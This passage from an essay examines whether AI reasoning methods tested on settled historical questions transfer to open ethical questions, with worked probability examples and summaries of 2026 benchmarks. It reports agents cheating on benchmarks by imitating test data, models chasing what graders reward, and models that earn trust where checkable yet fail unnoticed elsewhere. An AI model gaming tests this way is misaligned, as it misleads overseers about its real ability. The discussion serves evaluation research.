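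Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers. The first is that some bad intuitions come from human limitations that an AI may not share, such as being unable to picture the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. The second is that models learn human intuitions from human text, and current models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Historical models make the second answer less reassuring. TypewriterLM presumably picked up nineteenth-century intuitions about empire and the place of women along with its intuitions about pain. If models get their moral starting points from text, they also get the errors of the period in which it was written. The proposal to test on confident cases has the same weakness, because a tester in 1850 would have been confident about different cases.

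If developers train a model until it passes the test, a pass shows mainly that the training worked. Strong models seem to be good at finding what a grader rewards. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. That is one writer's impression, but such a model would do best on a philosophical test and worst on the open questions the test stands in for. The usual reply is to keep some test items hidden from developers. This protects the score, but it can't show how the model would do on questions that will never be graded.

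### What a pass changes

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose a model is good everywhere, good only where answers are checkable, or poor. The tester starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for these possibilities, and expects a model of either of the first two kinds to pass a retrodiction test 80% of the time and a poor model to pass 20% of the time.

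| What the model is like | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good everywhere | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Good only where answers are checkable | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

To get the column for a pass, the tester multiplies each starting probability by the chance of passing, which gives 0.24, 0.32 and 0.06, and then divides each result by their sum, 0.62. The model is now much less likely to be poor. But the ratio of the first row to the second is still 3 to 4, so the pass did not help the tester decide whether the model's skill extends beyond checkable questions.

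More tests of the same kind don't help either, because passing them can only rule out the possibility that the model is poor. The probability that the model is good everywhere is 0.42 after a second independent pass, and it can't rise above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, however many tests the model passes. A failure is more useful to someone deciding whether to take the model's advice on ethics, since it roughly halves the probability that the model is good everywhere.

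The result depends on the assumption that the first two kinds of model pass equally often. Defenders of retrodiction tests can fairly challenge this assumption because, although the items have known answers today, at the cutoff the evidence was thin and nobody could check. A model whose skill is limited to questions with plenty of evidence should do worse on these items than on ordinary science questions. Suppose such a model passes only 50% of the time. A pass then makes "good everywhere" more probable (0.48) than "good only where answers are checkable" (0.40), with 0.12 left for the third possibility.

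A skeptic will answer that the skill is limited in another way. The model may have learned how arguments in chemistry and logic tend to turn out, because old texts are full of such disputes that had already ended by its cutoff. It would then do as well on the question Buchner settled with yeast as a model that is good in every field, but it would have learned nothing about how to argue over what people owe one another. The value of the test depends on which side is right about why a model might fail to transfer. It therefore makes sense to choose items on which the two explanations predict different scores, such as disputes in fields that had produced no settled answers before the cutoff.

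Training on the test makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is good everywhere. If training raises a poor model's chance of passing from 20% to 60%, a pass increases the probability that the model is good everywhere only from 30% to 32%.

The kind of model in the middle row of the table is also the dangerous one, because it earns trust and then fails where nobody will notice. Unlike a wrong forecast, which events eventually expose, a wrong answer in ethics can remain accepted for centuries. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this risk for AI systems that do research on AI safety. Even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, its work on questions that are hard to judge could look compelling and contain critical errors that neither people nor other systems spot. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded.

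### Will consciousness go the way of vitalism?

Some philosophers have tried to apply a lesson from a settled question to an open one. Many biologists once thought that no mechanism could account for life, and they were wrong. These philosophers conclude that people who now think no mechanism can account for conscious experience are probably wrong too.

This argument attacks a distinction David Chalmers drew in 1995 between the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how the brain discriminates colors or directs attention, and the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with an inner experience. Daniel Dennett replied the next year by imagining a vitalist who grants that science may explain the easy problems of life, such as reproduction, growth and self-repair, but insists that the hard problem of life itself will remain. Today that sounds silly, because once biologists had explained how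 organisms do these things, no separate problem of life remained.

Chalmers thinks that vitalism and consciousness differ in what needed explaining. Vitalists doubted that physical processes could *do* certain things, such as build a complete larva from half an embryo. They proposed a vital force to explain these abilities, and it was no longer needed once chemistry explained them. Experience, in his view, is itself one of the facts a theory has to account for, rather than something proposed to explain other facts. Explaining everything the brain does would still leave open why doing it feels like something.

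History gives both Chalmers and Dennett some support. Driesch fits Chalmers's description very well, since his whole argument was that no machine could restore the proportions of a severed gut. But the vitalists who thought that physical detail could never explain life sound much more like Dennett's imaginary vitalist. If enough real vitalists thought that way, then people have been wrong before when they felt strongly that an explanation left something out. That should lower anyone's confidence in the same feeling about consciousness a little, but it can't show that the feeling is mistaken.

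Chalmers also cites a precedent from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists tried hard to explain electricity and magnetism in purely mechanical terms, but they failed, and physicists came to accept electric charge and the electromagnetic field as basic features of nature. Chalmers suggests that we may have to accept experience as basic too.

Developers would have trouble using a retrodiction test to choose between these precedents. Suppose they compare two rules. One tells the model to expect that a familiar kind of mechanism will explain any apparent mystery, and the other tells it to allow for new basic ingredients when familiar explanations repeatedly fail. The first would do well on fermentation, and the second on electromagnetism in 1860. If the test happens to include five cases like vitalism and one like electromagnetism, the first rule will score higher, and the developers will reach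 a verdict about consciousness that depends on the mix of cases in their test.

A good method should have flagged Driesch's step from "I can't think of a mechanism" to "there is no mechanism". Applied to consciousness, the same method should flag that step wherever it occurs in an argument that experience is not physical. Chalmers says his argument doesn't contain it. He claims that explaining functions is the wrong kind of explanation, whatever mechanisms are found. The method would not settle whether he is right, but it would usefully direct attention to that question, on which he and Dennett already disagree.

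### Checkable skill and judgment in current models

AI safety research offers a rough preview of whether success carries over to open questions, because some of its problems can be scored and others depend on judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied problems that can be scored. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and made-up claims. Five agents at a time proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

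The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a benchmark score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. For each fault, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%.

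The researchers then tested whether the gains carried over. For each of the ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had kept hidden from the agents. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and in almost every comparison on longer simulated conversations that nobody had used to choose the methods. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Likewise, developers who choose reasoning rules on forecasting questions alone can expect rules that suit forecasting, so they should probably require gains in several fields at once, measured with the same strict average.

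The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, in some cases by building training data to imitate the benchmark. In this study, success carried over only from one measured quantity to another.

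Models appear to do much worse on the part that depends on judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs and an answer key based on the judgments of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models available for practical work, did about as well as random guessing.

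The TASTE answer key records expert opinion rather than established truth, so this result doesn't clearly show that skill is limited to questions whose answers can be checked. When ten researchers first scored 135 proposals, one person's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. To get a usable key, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only judgments that someone felt strongly confident about, with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They checked these against the scores of people who had not taken part in the same discussion. This guards against two colleagues persuading each other, but not against an error that the whole field shares, which could also have affected a similar benchmark built by Comte's contemporaries about what astronomy would achieve. A model that scored 50% might have no judgment or might have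 seen something the experts missed, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

The sample is also small. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even the best model was barely outside the range expected from chance. Part of the shortfall arose because, when two proposals answered the same question, models judged them largely by how well they answered it, despite instructions not to. On 18 such pairs, removing the question raised the models' scores by 17 points. On pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

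How models compare with experts can depend on what their answers are scored against. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts on their taste in experiments, where results can supply the answer. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention analyses of experimental taste in which AI has now passed the expert baseline. In their own field, empirical political economy, they found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most researchers accept the same rules for designing a study well, but they have no such shared rules for deciding whether a question is worth asking.

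Other benchmarks of judgment base their answer keys on what researchers did or thought. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to the format of a retrodiction test. It gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The answer key records what a community chose to work on, which may have reflected fashion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores as its key. Models were persistently too optimistic, according to the abstract. The same optimism would greatly lower a model's score on the famous philosophical disputes, because the doubter usually won them.

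General measures of ability don't show whether a model's success carries over to open questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index. The blogger williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, goes further and calls models' weakness at philosophy-like reasoning almost unrelated to their overall ability. The evidence is too weak to support that claim, since the benchmarks of judgment are small and mostly measure agreement with people. But the results so far do favor the middle row of the table, "good only where answers are checkable", over the first, "good everywhere". A tester who took them seriously might start with a probability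 of 0.5 for the middle row and 0.2 for the first. A pass would then raise the first to about 0.26.

williawa also thinks that nobody should hurry to fix the weakness. Today's models are already somewhat misaligned, in this view, and poor reasoning about abstract questions helps to stop them from turning scattered bad tendencies into a coherent plan. If so, a method that did transfer to open questions would carry a risk of its own.

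### From a weak model to a strong one

A developer who tests reasoning methods on talkie also has to assume that the results carry over from a small model trained on text up to 1930 to the far stronger model that people will ask for advice. Chen and colleagues' training methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The difference in size between talkie and a current frontier model is probably much greater, and the two were also trained on text from different periods.

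TASTE shows that even models of the same generation can respond differently to the same help. With more reasoning, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60%, and it was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them singly. Sample judgments from human experts helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. Baig and colleagues found from the models' explanations that those given samples often used crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. If the benefits of more reasoning and sample judgments don't carry over from one frontier model to the next, the benefit of asking a model to make the best case against its first answer may not carry over from talkie to frontier models.

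Invented numbers can illustrate the loss. Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 50% chance of improving a strong model's philosophical reasoning. If it does, there is a 40% chance that it also improves talkie's score, since talkie often loses track of the argument. If it doesn't, there is still a 25% chance that it improves talkie's score, for example by correcting a mistake that strong models no longer make. An improvement on talkie then raises the developer's confidence that the method helps strong models to 62%, and no improvement lowers it to 44%, so neither result should change anyone's plans very much.

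Testing the method on historical models of several sizes would be more informative. If it adds 12 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 8 for one with 4 billion and 4 for talkie, it is probably correcting a weakness that disappears as models get larger. If the gain grows with model size, that is some reason to expect a gain in a larger model, but a developer would still be extrapolating from three models to a much larger one.

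Some findings about weak models may carry over better than scores do. Suppose talkie's arguments from analogy are wrong far more often than its arguments from failed experiments. Arguments from analogy could be less reliable for any reasoner, including a human. The developer can check this by sorting the arguments of nineteenth-century scientists in the same way. A pattern found in both talkie and the scientists is more likely to hold for a strong model than one found only in talkie.

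### Testing transfer itself

Nobody can directly measure whether success carries over to open questions, but a tester can measure whether it carries over from one kind of settled question to another. The simplest way is to choose methods using questions settled by evidence, then score those methods on questions settled by proof.

The tester starts with several methods, say five, each a set of reasoning rules written by people who have not seen the test questions. A historical model uses each method to answer the same few hundred questions about experiments from just after its cutoff. The tester ranks the methods by score and records the ranking before running all five on formal questions, which are ones that a proof has settled. Most of the formal questions should be minor, because running five methods on the famous disputes would use those up. If the two rankings are similar, some of what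 makes a method good is common to empirical and formal questions.

A rank correlation measures the resemblance:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose that the sets of rules ranked 1 to 5 on empirical items rank 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th on formal ones. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Chance alone would produce 0.8 or more in 8 of the 120 possible orders, or about 7% of the time. The same ρ across ten sets of rules would be much stronger evidence. The tester should also run the experiment in reverse, choosing on formal items and scoring on empirical ones, since a rule such as "look for a counterexample" may carry over in only one direction.

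A high correlation could still come from rules that make the model doubt everything, so both sets of questions should include related pairs with opposite answers.

Testing a method across more fields in sequence would give better evidence about whether its success carries over from settled questions to open ones. A tester could pick the method that does best on mathematics and measure its lead over an ordinary prompt on forecasting, then on the history of science, then on the settled philosophical disputes. If the lead falls from 12 points to 9 to 6, that suggests little of it will remain on ethics. If it stays near 10 throughout, that is the best evidence for transfer that anyone is likely to get. People will disagree about whether ethics is one step beyond the disputes about proof and perception or many steps.

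On questions with no answer key, a tester can still look for signs of bad reasoning. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and the models that changed more also tended to agree less with the experts. The same check works for ethics, where a tester can reverse the order of two moral positions, or swap which political side an argument favors, and see whether the answer changes. If a method that did best on settled questions also makes answers to open questions steadier, it has improved them in one respect. Steadiness is a low standard, though, because a dogmatist's answers would be steady too.

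Agreement between different models could be stronger evidence. Shulman points out that scientists of every religion reach the same conclusions about dinosaurs, which is good evidence that their methods track something real. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests trusting AI systems where those with different starting points converge. Current models learned from much the same text, which could explain their agreement. Historical models trained on different languages would provide a better test. If a method brought models of classical Chinese, Polish and English text closer together on a moral question that their traditions answered differently, shared training data would be a much less likely explanation. All three models would need to be far more capable than they are now.

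Human experts can provide a last comparison. Bentham's Bulldog describes an escalating ladder, in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than their conclusions, and the best systems help grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write, which one reader of the essay doubted. Some of the necessary work may already be under way. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement offers philosophers, economists and lawyers four-month positions that include building tests for questions with "no single checkable answer". A tester could apply the methods that did best on settled disputes to open questions and have such experts grade the answers without knowing which method produced them. If the grades followed the earlier ranking, two imperfect measures would agree. If they didn't, someone would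 have to decide whether the experts or the old disputes were the better guide, which is also an open philosophical question.
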